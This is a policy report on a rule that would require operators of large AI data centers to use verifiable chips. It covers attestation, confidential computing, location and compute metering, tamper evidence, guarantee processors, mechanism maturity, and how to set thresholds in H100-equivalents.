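# Requiring Verified Hardware in Large AI Data Centers: Designing the Rule and Predicting How Chipmakers Respond

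## What it means to require verified hardware of data center operators

A verified-hardware requirement for AI data centers is a rule that lets operators of very large computing clusters use only chips that can prove certain facts about themselves. A modest rule might require proof that a chip is a genuine unit of a given model and runs approved firmware (the low-level software built into a device), while a more ambitious one might require proof that the chip took part in a training run no larger than a stated size. The rule binds the company that buys and runs the chips, not the chipmaker. Supporters hope that chipmakers will add the necessary features anyway, because their largest customers can no longer buy chips without them.

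The chips in question are accelerators, processors specialised for training and running AI models, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia designs most of the accelerators sold on the open market, and AMD is its best-known American rival. Several cloud companies design their own, including Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Microsoft (Maia). An article in American Affairs put Nvidia's share of the market for the most advanced AI chip designs at 80 to 95 percent, though that figure may leave out chips that cloud companies design for themselves and never sell. Manufacturing is also concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for international agreements on AI.

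The buyers are mostly cloud companies and AI developers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. A duty on owners would therefore apply to identifiable companies for more than three quarters of the chips. The count does not show how few companies hold most of them, which matters because the force of the rule depends on what fraction of a chipmaker's accelerator sales goes to operators large enough to fall under it (the "covered share").

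### What a chip can prove

Attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity, firmware or software state. An outsider can check the statement, which is signed with a secret key held in a small protected part of the chip called the root of trust. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed controls for facilities that hold valuable AI models, describes a typical use. Before sending sensitive data, the sender checks that the recipient is a legitimate accelerator running authorised firmware, without having to trust the computer that houses it.

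Much of this already exists. Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centers are uncompromised, and Nvidia built confidential computing into its H100 accelerator, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, 2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Confidential computing runs work inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and provides attestation of what runs there. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip-tracking legislation, says major cloud providers use attestation to check the integrity of their workloads.

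These features are meant to protect a customer from a cloud provider or a remote hacker. A regulator has to worry about the operator, who might want to cheat, owns the building, can open the servers and has months to work on them. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri warn that the protections on current chips do not hold against an attacker with physical access. Claims about how chips are *used* are even harder to verify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing how much computation went into a model with a guarantee processor, an auxiliary chip that sits between the accelerator and the outside world, observes what goes in and out, and produces verifiable claims about it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering of computation as still requiring research and development. A rule therefore has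 to specify what it means by "verified hardware", because the term can refer to something a buyer can order today or something no one has yet built.

### Three levers

A government that wants such features on accelerators can put the obligation in at least three places.

A supply-side mandate applies to the chipmaker. One example is the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. The version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would require a safeguard against smuggling on covered chips sent abroad.

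A buyer requirement binds the operator. The closest thing to a real example is the US Commerce Department's January 2025 export framework, usually called the diffusion rule. It offered data center companies an approved status, "validated end user", with baseline security obligations that were to apply from January 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. One obligation, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, was to keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) behind a narrow, well-defined interface, so that even a rogue employee with physical access could not steal them. Operators would have had to find equipment that could do this. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, so the obligations never took effect.

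A purchase commitment places the obligation on the party that pays. A government or a group of companies promises to buy a set quantity of a product that meets a specification, or to pay a top-up on each unit. Donors have used such commitments to encourage companies to produce new vaccines.

A buyer requirement and a purchase commitment both work through demand, but a requirement only sets a condition on demand and guarantees no volume. Suppose a chipmaker sells a million accelerators a year, 600,000 of them to operators under the rule. It puts those 600,000 sales at risk if it ignores the rule, but it isn't guaranteed any of them if it complies. The operators may run their old chips for longer, keep new clusters just under the threshold, build in another country or choose a competitor's compliant product. A purchase commitment for 50,000 units covers far fewer sales, but the chipmaker can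 count on them in its business plan. The commitment also costs the buyer money and leaves the other 950,000 chips unchanged.

A supply-side mandate takes away the chipmaker's choice about whether to offer verified hardware, but only where the regulator has some legal authority over the company or its products. A requirement on buyers can reach a foreign chipmaker through its domestic customers. The distinction nearly disappears when a cloud company designs its own accelerators, because a duty on Google as an operator is in practice a duty on Google as a chip designer.

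### Where the proposal comes from

The idea grew out of export controls, and its first versions offered chipmakers a reward and required nothing of buyers. In October 2023, as the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip sales to China, it asked the industry for hardware-based solutions that might earn a chip an exemption. Three months later, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) proposed "advance export market commitments". The Commerce Department would specify security features, and chip firms that built them in would get assurances about future access to foreign markets. For instance, the department might promise not to extend controls to new countries, or relax its presumption against licences for lower-risk customers in China.

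The name comes from the vaccine schemes, but here the government buys nothing and promises only permission to sell. Aarne, Fist and Withers counted this as an advantage because export restrictions had already cost chip firms so much revenue that regained access could fund the research without public money. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work. However, the scheme rewards chipmakers only in markets that the government has closed or might credibly close, and it gives them no reason to change what they sell at home.

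In December 2024 Fist, Burga and Chilukuri proposed a licensing scheme based on the same idea. Exports to a country such as Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates would get a presumption of approval if the chips could verify their location, and a presumption of denial if they could not. They also called for standards. No regulator can oblige a company to buy "verified" chips until a document defines the term. The US standards agency NIST already defines four levels of security for secure processors, and an industry consortium, the Open Compute Project, maintains an open specification called Caliptra for hardware-level protection of chips, but someone still had to identify the gaps in these when applied to AI hardware.

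In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues shifted attention to buyers. They advise policymakers who want to speed up the technology to "create a demand for the technology" in three ways. Export rules could require hardware security features. Security standards for data centers, such as FedRAMP, the programme through which US federal agencies approve cloud services, could require tamper protection and attestation. Agencies could also ask for these features when they buy chips for high-security work, provided this would not significantly hamper the purchase. The FedRAMP suggestion is in effect a requirement on buyers, but a weak one, because a cloud company can avoid it by giving up federal customers.

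Petrie and colleagues recommend these policies in addition to direct funding of research. In the path they sketch, the security features first spread because customers want them, and governments make them compulsory only once a working design exists. They also report that in many cases the main obstacle is a missing standard. For example, no standard yet applies to tamper protection for AI chips. They are confident that demand can spread a technology and make it more secure, but the claim that a purchasing rule could create one goes further.

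By 2026, some proposals based the duty on size alone. National regulators would require any data center above a set computing capacity to produce cryptographically verifiable telemetry, meaning automatic records of the cluster's activity that an outsider can check without seeing the model or its data. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include on-chip verification mechanisms alongside inspectors, cameras and chip registries. Under those proposals, states would monitor one another, and a national purchasing rule could at most supply suitable hardware for that monitoring.

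The literature behind the proposal is small, and the same people wrote much of it. Fist is an author of both CNAS papers, and Aarne is an author of the first one and of the 2025 report. Because of this overlap, agreement among these works is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent works would be.

### Why chipmakers might not build the features unaided

Ammann and Dalrymple, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, give the fullest answer to the objection that chipmakers would sell attestation without any rule if customers wanted it. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, their essay for the think tank IFP, compares AI to the used-car market before the odometer. Buyers held back because only sellers knew how far a car had travelled. Once odometers recorded the distance, honest sellers could prove their claims and the market thrived. AI developers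 are now in the sellers' position because they cannot prove how they trained a model or which safeguards they applied without opening the model to an auditor.

Ammann and Dalrymple see demand for such proof among developers, data center providers and customers. They still expect the market to fall short because, they argue, no existing firm has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. Part of the benefit is also public safety, which private companies undersupply, and they cite the persistent cost of ransomware. The data centers built over the next few years will contain most of the AI hardware of the future, so most chips will lack any features that arrive late.

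The odometer comparison is slightly too favorable. Manufacturers have a reason to fit an instrument that makes their product easier to sell, but with accelerators the chipmaker would bear the cost while the benefit went to AI developers, their customers, and the public. Sellers can also wind an odometer back, a practice the US Congress outlawed in 1972. A chip's record of its own use needs similar protection, so most proposals include tamper evidence, which leaves a lasting trace if someone opens or alters the device.

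The evidence so far fits a narrower version of the claim. As Petrie and colleagues point out, demand for secure models and data has already driven chipmakers to build confidential computing without a mandate. Chipmakers have been slower to build protection against the chip's own owner, and it is hard to see which customer would pay extra for that. A requirement on buyers would give them a reason to pay by making this protection a condition of running a large cluster.

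Ammann and Dalrymple instead propose an open research programme of three years and about $30 million, enough to produce a mature prototype that industry could then take over. The market-failure argument supports some intervention, but it does not establish that the buyer should be the party regulated. A production-ready chip would cost far more than a prototype, but $30 million is trivial for a company like Nvidia, so if it has not spent the money, lack of funds is probably not the reason.

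### No such rule is in force

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction is known to require operators of large AI data centers to use verified hardware. The best evidence is Ansari's April survey, which found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported computing figures from companies, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. The EU attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 US order that required companies to report large clusters. Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. The survey compared only these three, so it is less certain that China and other countries have no such requirement.

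More recent American measures resemble a verified hardware requirement but don't impose one. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 on chip sales to overseas data centers works through export licences and checks on customers, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Senator Mark Warner's data center bill, which Congress has not passed, would place a federal duty on any facility that draws 25 megawatts or more, but operators would have to disclose their electricity, water and land use, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Lawmakers were also preparing to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill in early December, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Those bills restrict sales abroad, so an American company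 filling a data center in Texas could still buy any accelerators it liked.

There is thus no case of this exact rule to show whether demand from regulated buyers moves chipmakers more than a mandate placed on the chipmakers themselves. A chipmaker that stands to lose its biggest customers has a strong reason to redesign its product. But when one company designs most of the accelerators on sale, those customers may have no other supplier. A regulator that holds to the rule would then be stopping the country's largest AI projects while it waits for a company it has chosen not to regulate. A mandate on the chipmaker avoids that standoff, but it puts the regulator in direct conflict with the company that knows most about what is feasible.

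## Writing the hardware specification

The rule's requirements determine whether a regulator ever faces that standoff. Nvidia already sells accelerators that can identify themselves and report their firmware, so a rule that required only this would not delay any data center. No company is known to sell an accelerator that can prove how large a training run was. The drafter has to choose a requirement between these two and describe it precisely enough for an engineer to tell whether a product meets it.

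### One attestation exchange

Every version of the rule relies on attestation, so the drafter needs to know what a signed report contains. A developer's forum post, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, outlines the sequence for Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs. The verifier, which might be a regulator's server, generates a fresh random number *r*, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine. A control processor on the GPU collects measurements *m*, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and driver software. It attaches the nonce and signs the result with the GPU's private key *k*, so the verifier gets back *m*, *r* and Sign(*k*; *m*, *r*). Nvidia fuses the key into the chip at the factory and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

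To decide whether to believe the report, the verifier follows the chain of certificates from the GPU's public key to Nvidia's root certificate and confirms that Nvidia has revoked none of them. It checks the signature and makes sure that *r* is the number it sent. Then it compares *m* with reference values, the fingerprints that an unaltered copy of the same firmware version would produce. Nvidia publishes these values for GPUs, network cards and switches on a public server, according to the wiki of the internet standards body IETF.

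Each of these checks blocks a different way of cheating. An operator running altered firmware could resend an honest report from last month, but it would contain last month's nonce. Editing the measurements would break the signature. The operator could sign a false report with its own key, but Nvidia has issued no certificate for that key. The remaining option is to extract the chip's private key, which would let anyone who obtained it forge the chip's reports. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) contrasts attestation with secure boot, in which a chip refuses to load firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. Secure boot needs only a public key that no one can overwrite, so the chip holds no secret that an attacker could steal.

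Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything the exchange produces: the hardware model, a unique device number, the firmware and driver versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging features are on, and whether the measurements match. None of these entries describes what the GPU is computing. A pass proves that a genuine chip was running known firmware at the time of the check, but that chip could be training a model far above a legal limit. And if 10,000 GPUs pass, the regulator still knows nothing about another 2,000 that the operator never enrolled.

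The exchange typically happens only once, at startup, before a model's owner releases the model's decryption key to the machine. A regulator would want it repeated. It also covers one component at a time. In a setup Intel describes, one service verifies the CPU side of a server and Nvidia's service separately verifies the GPU. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of confidential computing, warn that protection for one component does not automatically extend to the paths between components. Another gap is the relay attack, in which an operator forwards the verifier's question to a clean machine elsewhere and passes back its genuine answer. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, list this among the industry's unsolved problems, along with gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

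The drafter has to write the attestation policy. It must specify which firmware versions are accepted, how often each chip must report, how soon after a security fix the old version is no longer accepted, and who does the checking. Nvidia's own service compares the evidence with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail, so a rule that accepted this result would let the chipmaker certify its own products. A regulator could run its own verifier using software that Nvidia offers, but the certificates and reference values would still come from Nvidia.

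### Identity and approved firmware

The least demanding specification requires what the exchange above already provides, plus secure boot. Nvidia already offers its customers something close to this. In May 2026 it made its Fleet Intelligence service generally available at no charge. The service checks the integrity of every enrolled GPU daily or on demand and produces a report that the operator can download. Its attestation feature works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, even though Hopper chips can attest through Nvidia's confidential computing tools. Newer switches and network cards, which are also part of a cluster, can attest as well, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

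Google remotely checks the chips in its own data centers, but a regulator would need those results in a form it could verify independently. It is less clear whether AMD's Instinct accelerators and Amazon's Trainium chips qualify, so a drafter should get written answers from both companies before assuming they do.

At this level, the rule would not require Nvidia to build anything. Operators would have to switch on features they can now ignore and let an outsider see the results. This would be useful because almost everything else starts from a list of genuine chips with unique numbers, but it would tell us little about whether demand can get a chipmaker to design something new.

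### Confidential computing across many accelerators

A stricter specification would require the cluster to run its work inside protected areas and attest to the software there. Ansari's April survey described this technology as limited to a single GPU, but Nvidia's HGX B200 and B300 systems protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypt the links between them. Nvidia's rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their interconnects. The cloud company CoreWeave was offering it by October 2026, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026).

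A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still contain about 1,400 such racks, and a claim about one training run would have to cover all of them. In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson described a scheme for extending the protection across several machines, but they also called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system.

The slowdown looks tolerable. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. In its published tests on a B300 system, throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on the length of the requests and how many the system handled at once. Those tests measured a trained model answering requests. Training moves data differently, so a drafter who wants to cover training runs should ask for separate figures.

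Other chipmakers are behind Nvidia on confidential computing. Google's TPUs do not yet support it, according to elsiejang1's Substack essay *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. AMD has a confidential computing feature, SEV-SNP, but Ansari notes that its attestation covers mainly the CPU. Anthropic trains and deploys its models on Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips, so a rule at this level might disqualify some of the hardware it uses. The rule is supposed to change what Nvidia does, but Nvidia would already comply, and the pressure would fall on its competitors. Unless they caught up quickly, the rule might oblige large operators to buy from Nvidia.

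Confidential computing also complicates oversight because it hides the work being done. When an AI developer rents a cluster, the protected area conceals the work from the cloud provider, who might otherwise have been able to tell the regulator about it. When the developer owns the cluster, it decides what runs inside the protected area and who receives the attestation. Nvidia cautions customers that the feature "does not certify a workload by itself". To be useful for oversight, a specification has to name the software that must run inside the protected area, for example a logging program that the regulator has inspected, and require attestation of that program.

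### Location

Some proposals would have a chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply, which the chip signs with a private key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. This holds only while the key stays inside the chip, since a device with a copy of the key could answer from anywhere.

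Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, for less than $1 million in total over several years. Nvidia's fleet software has a similar but weaker feature. It can estimate a GPU's position from the delay to Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as locating it by IP address, according to PC Guide. Operators choose whether to install the software. When Nvidia announced the service, it stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

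Location verification was designed to counter smuggling. It is less useful for a domestic purchasing rule because the regulator already knows where a 100,000-GPU data center is. Verification would only show whether chips enrolled at one site have moved to another, and a periodic count might show that just as well.

### Claims about the workload

Regulators most want chips to verify how many arithmetic operations a training run used, because laws and proposals commonly limit that number, but this claim is also the hardest to specify. The obvious approach is to put a tamper-resistant meter on each chip. Ansari reports that the H100 already has internal counters for operations, memory accesses and network traffic. Engineers use them for debugging, but the firmware can access them, so an operator who controlled the firmware might be able to falsify the counts. James Petrie, a researcher on hardware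 guarantees, has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for defenses against someone who monitors their power use or disturbs their voltage.

Even a perfect meter on each chip could not distinguish one very large training run from several smaller ones. About 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed perform roughly 10^26 operations, and their meters would show the same totals whether the chips did one run or ten runs a tenth the size. To tell these apart, the regulator has to know which chips worked together and on what. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, therefore treat proof of a cluster's configuration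 as a separate mechanism. They suggest encrypting the links between accelerators, so that only chips that have exchanged keys can work together and the set of keys shows which chips were connected to each other.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a software alternative, in which programs run in protected areas on the CPUs that manage the accelerators and record how a model was trained. It names two companies working on this, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. This approach needs no new accelerator, but it depends on the security of existing hardware.

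In current products, the claims that Nvidia's GPUs sign contain nothing about the operations performed. Fleet Intelligence collects data on how busy each GPU is, but it uses a program that operators install on their own machines. An honest company could use those figures to fill in a form, but like the self-reported numbers regulators already work with, they would not be much use against a company that wanted to lie.

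### Tamper evidence

Everything above assumes that the private key stays inside the chip and that the chip follows its firmware. Physical attacks have already defeated commercial attestation. A rule can therefore treat a signed report as strong evidence against remote hackers, misconfigured machines and casual dishonesty, but not as conclusive when the operator owns the hardware and has a lot to gain from cheating.

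The obvious response is to add protection against physical tampering, but the drafter should specify which kind. Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper evidence, which leaves marks when someone breaks into the accelerator, from tamper response, which permanently disables it. Tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, provided that no one could open a large number of devices unnoticed. A promise about future use needs tamper response, because an operator who has decided to break the promise openly would not care about leaving marks.

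Tamper evidence is enough for a purchasing rule that relies on reports and later checks. Tamper response would be hard to impose on a data center, because technicians open servers all the time and a false alarm would destroy a very expensive chip. But tamper evidence requires someone to inspect the devices, so the rule would need to give inspectors a right of entry.

Nvidia's attestation covers neither kind of protection, and its list of claims has no entry showing whether anyone has opened the package or the server. Until accelerators with such protection exist, a rule can require simpler measures, such as a register of device numbers that would let a verifier notice one chip responding to attestation requests for a hundred. The rule can also require that Nvidia's revocation mechanism serve the regulator, so that a chip stops counting as verified as soon as its key is known to have leaked.

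### A guarantee processor

The most ambitious specification would require a guarantee processor between the accelerator and the outside world. In the design Petrie and Aarne favor, a secure enclosure surrounds both chips, and the guarantee processor can record the accelerator's traffic, check it against a rule and, if the owner has agreed to this, block it. Verifiers then don't have to trust Nvidia's proprietary circuits, only the guarantee processor, whose design would be open to inspection.

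One promising place for the processor is the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. A modified controller would monitor the traffic between chips during a training run. Linked to its counterparts on the other accelerators, it could help count the run's total operations without double counting. The checks can be changed, but the processor accepts new ones only when an agreed set of parties has approved them. These might be the operator and the regulator for a national rule, or several governments for a treaty.

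Petrie and Aarne think that outside companies might be able to build the network version without the chipmaker's help. Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would be more secure, because signals that never leave the chip are much harder to intercept and a separate part is easier to detach. But only the chipmaker can build it in, and doing so takes years. The choice matters a great deal for a rule that aims to change chipmakers' behavior, because requiring an integrated guarantee processor puts direct pressure on Nvidia, whereas an add-on lets operators comply without Nvidia changing anything.

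The features on this list can also conflict. A guarantee device might plug into a spare slot in the server and read the accelerator's memory, which Nvidia's hardware permits. But Petrie and Aarne point out that confidential computing blocks this access, at least in the version available when they wrote in April 2025. If a specification requires both confidential computing and a device of this kind, there may be no hardware that meets it.

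No one sells a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne set out 25 design goals for it, including negligible effects on network speed and cooling. As rough guesses, they suggest that a 1 or 2 percent increase in data center cost would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, or 5 percent if regulations required it. Ansari adds that published work has not yet addressed how much speed is lost by sending all of a chip's traffic through another processor.

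### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari's survey is the most systematic account of what a rule could require. It sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose (monitoring, verification or enforcement) and grades each on a four-point scale. Several mechanisms get more than one grade because they have an easy and a hard version.

| Grade | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A prototype or production system works | Cloud billing records; workload classification in cooperative clouds; power monitoring; analysis of chip trade data; physical inspection; cloud access control; export controls; licensing based on reports |
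| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; location by software; chip registries; commercial remote attestation; limits on networking outside the chip; controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Metering on the chip; attestation of workloads; cryptographic proof of training; guarantee processors; attestation that withstands state attackers; hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
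| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties; networking limits built into the chip |

Nothing in the top row needs a new feature in the accelerator. Commercial attestation, the foundation of any verified-hardware rule, reaches only the second grade. The mechanisms that Ansari considers most important for treaties, such as on-chip metering and proof of training, are among the least mature. Ansari based the grades on a review of published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The grades can go out of date within months, as the single-GPU limit shows.

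A national purchasing rule can set a lower standard than a treaty between rivals would need. Ansari describes three tiers of adversary. Commercial companies that want to avoid costs or reporting duties would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and software, which existing techniques can in principle address. Well-funded groups outside government could also measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets, or disturb its voltage at the right moment to bypass a check. Governments could edit circuits with an ion beam, although doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be prohibitively expensive. The greater danger from a government is a backdoor inserted at the factory, which would affect an entire production run. Ansari concludes that protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two groups and ensure that cheating by a state leaves detectable traces.

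Companies under a buyer requirement belong to the commercial group, but that classification depends partly on motive. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centers can hire the same specialists as a government laboratory, and it might consider defeating the hardware worth the expense if a rule threatened its lead in AI. It is deterred because many employees would have to keep the secret and executives would risk prosecution. A specification for such companies can therefore probably accept weaker hardware than a treaty could, as long as the law protects those employees and punishes false reports.

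### Naming a design or naming a result

So far the specification has described features of a chip, which makes it a design rule. Such a rule might require every accelerator to contain a root of trust that conforms to a named standard and to return a signed report in a set format. A regulator could instead write a performance rule, which sets out what the operator must be able to show and leaves the method open. For example, it might require the operator to prove, on request, that no training run in the facility exceeded its declared size.

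An inspector can apply a design rule, and a chipmaker can read it and know what to build, but the rule needs a suitable standard. Ruiloba Portilla collected 84 standards from 19 organisations and found that only 12, or 14 percent, applied specifically to GPUs. Another 47 were neutral about the type of hardware, so the gap may be smaller than the 14 percent figure implies, and the counts rely on AI tools for much of the searching and sorting. Even so, each vendor has its own way of attesting, and no single protocol works across all of them. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a regulator must either specify particular vendors' implementations, which risks locking customers in, or accept several routes to compliance that differ in how much assurance they give.

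A performance rule deliberately takes the second course, and it allows methods that don't involve the accelerator at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method for entire clusters of 100,000 accelerators or more. A gateway device on every connection between the cluster and the outside world computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of all data that passes through. It sends only the hashes to the auditor, and the operator keeps the data. Later the auditor picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them, and a separate secure facility reruns the work to check whether the declared model produces those outputs. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of catching at least one.

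Neither the operator nor the auditor has to trust a processor that the other supplied. A passive optical splitter lets the operator see everything that goes to the auditor. The gateway rewrites unused fields in the network traffic and evens out the traffic's timing, because an operator could otherwise hide messages in either.

Cankaya and colleagues have published an untested design, and it relies on someone else to watch the building and make sure that no cable, radio or suitcase of disks bypasses the gateway. The device makes it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the data center, but does not stop the computation. The design also assumes a cluster that mainly answers customers' requests rather than trains new models. However, changes to the accelerator take years, while Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in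 a few months.

For oversight alone, a gateway at the edge of the operator's network is attractive. It works with any brand of chip, including chips already in place, and it doesn't depend on a secret key inside a device that the operator owns. But accepting it as compliance badly weakens the demand-side pressure on chipmakers. An operator that can satisfy the regulator with a gateway has no reason to refuse Nvidia's next accelerator, whatever verification features it lacks, so Nvidia risks no sales by leaving them out.

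A regulator could preserve some of chipmakers' incentive to build verified hardware by writing a performance rule and listing chip designs that automatically satisfy it, much as building codes set a safety standard and then list constructions that meet it. Buyers of verified accelerators would then not have to prove compliance another way. Chipmakers' incentive would be to offer this convenience, which might be minor, rather than to avoid losing their largest customers.

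## Setting the threshold and measuring the demand it captures

The threshold determines which operators the rule covers, and therefore how much a chipmaker could lose by ignoring the rule. It consists of a unit and a number. The unit has to be chosen first, because a purchasing rule can only use a quantity that the operator knows when it orders its chips.

### Four possible units

The EU AI Act's line of 10^25 operations applies to the training of a model, which hasn't happened yet when a company orders its hardware. If *N* chips with a peak speed of *p* run for a time *t* at a fraction *u* of that speed, they perform

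*C* = *N* × *p* × *u* × *t*

operations, and the buyer can change *t* at will. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 2,900 H100s reach 10^25 operations in 100 days, and half as many reach it in 200. A company ordering 2,000 H100s therefore cannot say whether it will be above the line. The measure suits duties on a model's developer, such as safety tests, but it can't steer a purchase.

The revoked 2023 US executive order also set a threshold for clusters, which Ansari gives as 10^20 operations per second combined with networking of 100 gigabits per second. A buyer can work out both figures from data sheets before buying. The network condition limits the threshold to machines connected tightly enough to train one model together.

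H100-equivalents express the same capacity as a count of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An operator can calculate this from a purchase order, and a regulator can compare the result with published estimates of chip ownership.

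Facility power is the earliest number available, because an operator has to secure electricity long before the chips arrive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates uses the GPU counts and power capacity that CoreWeave disclosed to estimate 1,472 watts for each H100 or H200, including its share of the server and network but not the cooling. At that rate, 1,000 H100s need about 1.5 megawatts, more than the one megawatt given by a common rule of thumb. Nvidia's newer B200 needs 2,080 watts but does about 2.5 times as much computing as an H100. A limit of 150 megawatts would therefore allow about 102,000 H100s, or 72,000 B200s with the computing capacity of 180,000 H100s, and it would allow more computing with each generation of chips. Power readings also don't show what the electricity is used for, and Ansari found no published study of how often other heavy computing is mistaken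 for AI training on the basis of these readings.

H100-equivalents seem to be the best unit for the legal threshold, while power can help regulators find sites that should have registered but didn't. Senator Warner's proposed threshold of 25 megawatts would work for finding those sites. It corresponds to about 17,000 H100s if all the power goes to computing equipment.

### Converting 10^20 operations per second into chips

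The executive order did not specify a numerical precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Precision matters because accelerators run roughly twice as fast each time the number of bits halves. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the order's threshold comes to

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100s.

The same legal threshold could mean a cluster of 100,000 chips or one of 10,000, depending on the chip and the number format. Reaching it takes 100,000 H100s calculating with 16-bit numbers, or 50,000 with 8-bit numbers. Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, still made up most of Nvidia's system shipments in the quarter to July 2026. Blackwell chips are 2.5 times as fast as the H100, so 40,000 reach the threshold at 16 bits and 20,000 at 8 bits. They can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't, and then 10,000 are enough.

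Advertised speeds can add another factor of two, because chipmakers often quote a "sparse" speed, which assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. The rule should use the "dense" speed, which doesn't assume this. It could handle precision as US export controls do, by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, which gives an H100 almost the same score at 8 bits as at 16. Below, 10^20 operations per second means dense 16-bit operations, or 100,000 H100-equivalents.

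Epoch AI reports that rack systems with Blackwell chips typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, including networking, so a system with 40,000 GPUs would typically cost less than $2 billion.

### How much of the demand falls under the rule

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 60 percent of the AI computing capacity that Nvidia has supplied. Their share of the world's total AI computing capacity is higher. Epoch AI estimates that it was 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That figure overstates how much the rule could affect Nvidia because it includes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all the computing capacity sold since 2022, and that around three quarters of Google's holding consists of its own TPUs.

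According to Nvidia's accounts, three direct customers made up 16, 15 and 13 percent of its revenue in the six months to July 2026, the first half of its 2027 financial year. These percentages don't show who ends up running the chips, because direct customers include distributors and server makers as well as cloud companies. A GPU bound for Microsoft may first be sold to an assembler in Taiwan, and direct customers headquartered there accounted for $27 billion of the July quarter's $96 billion in revenue.

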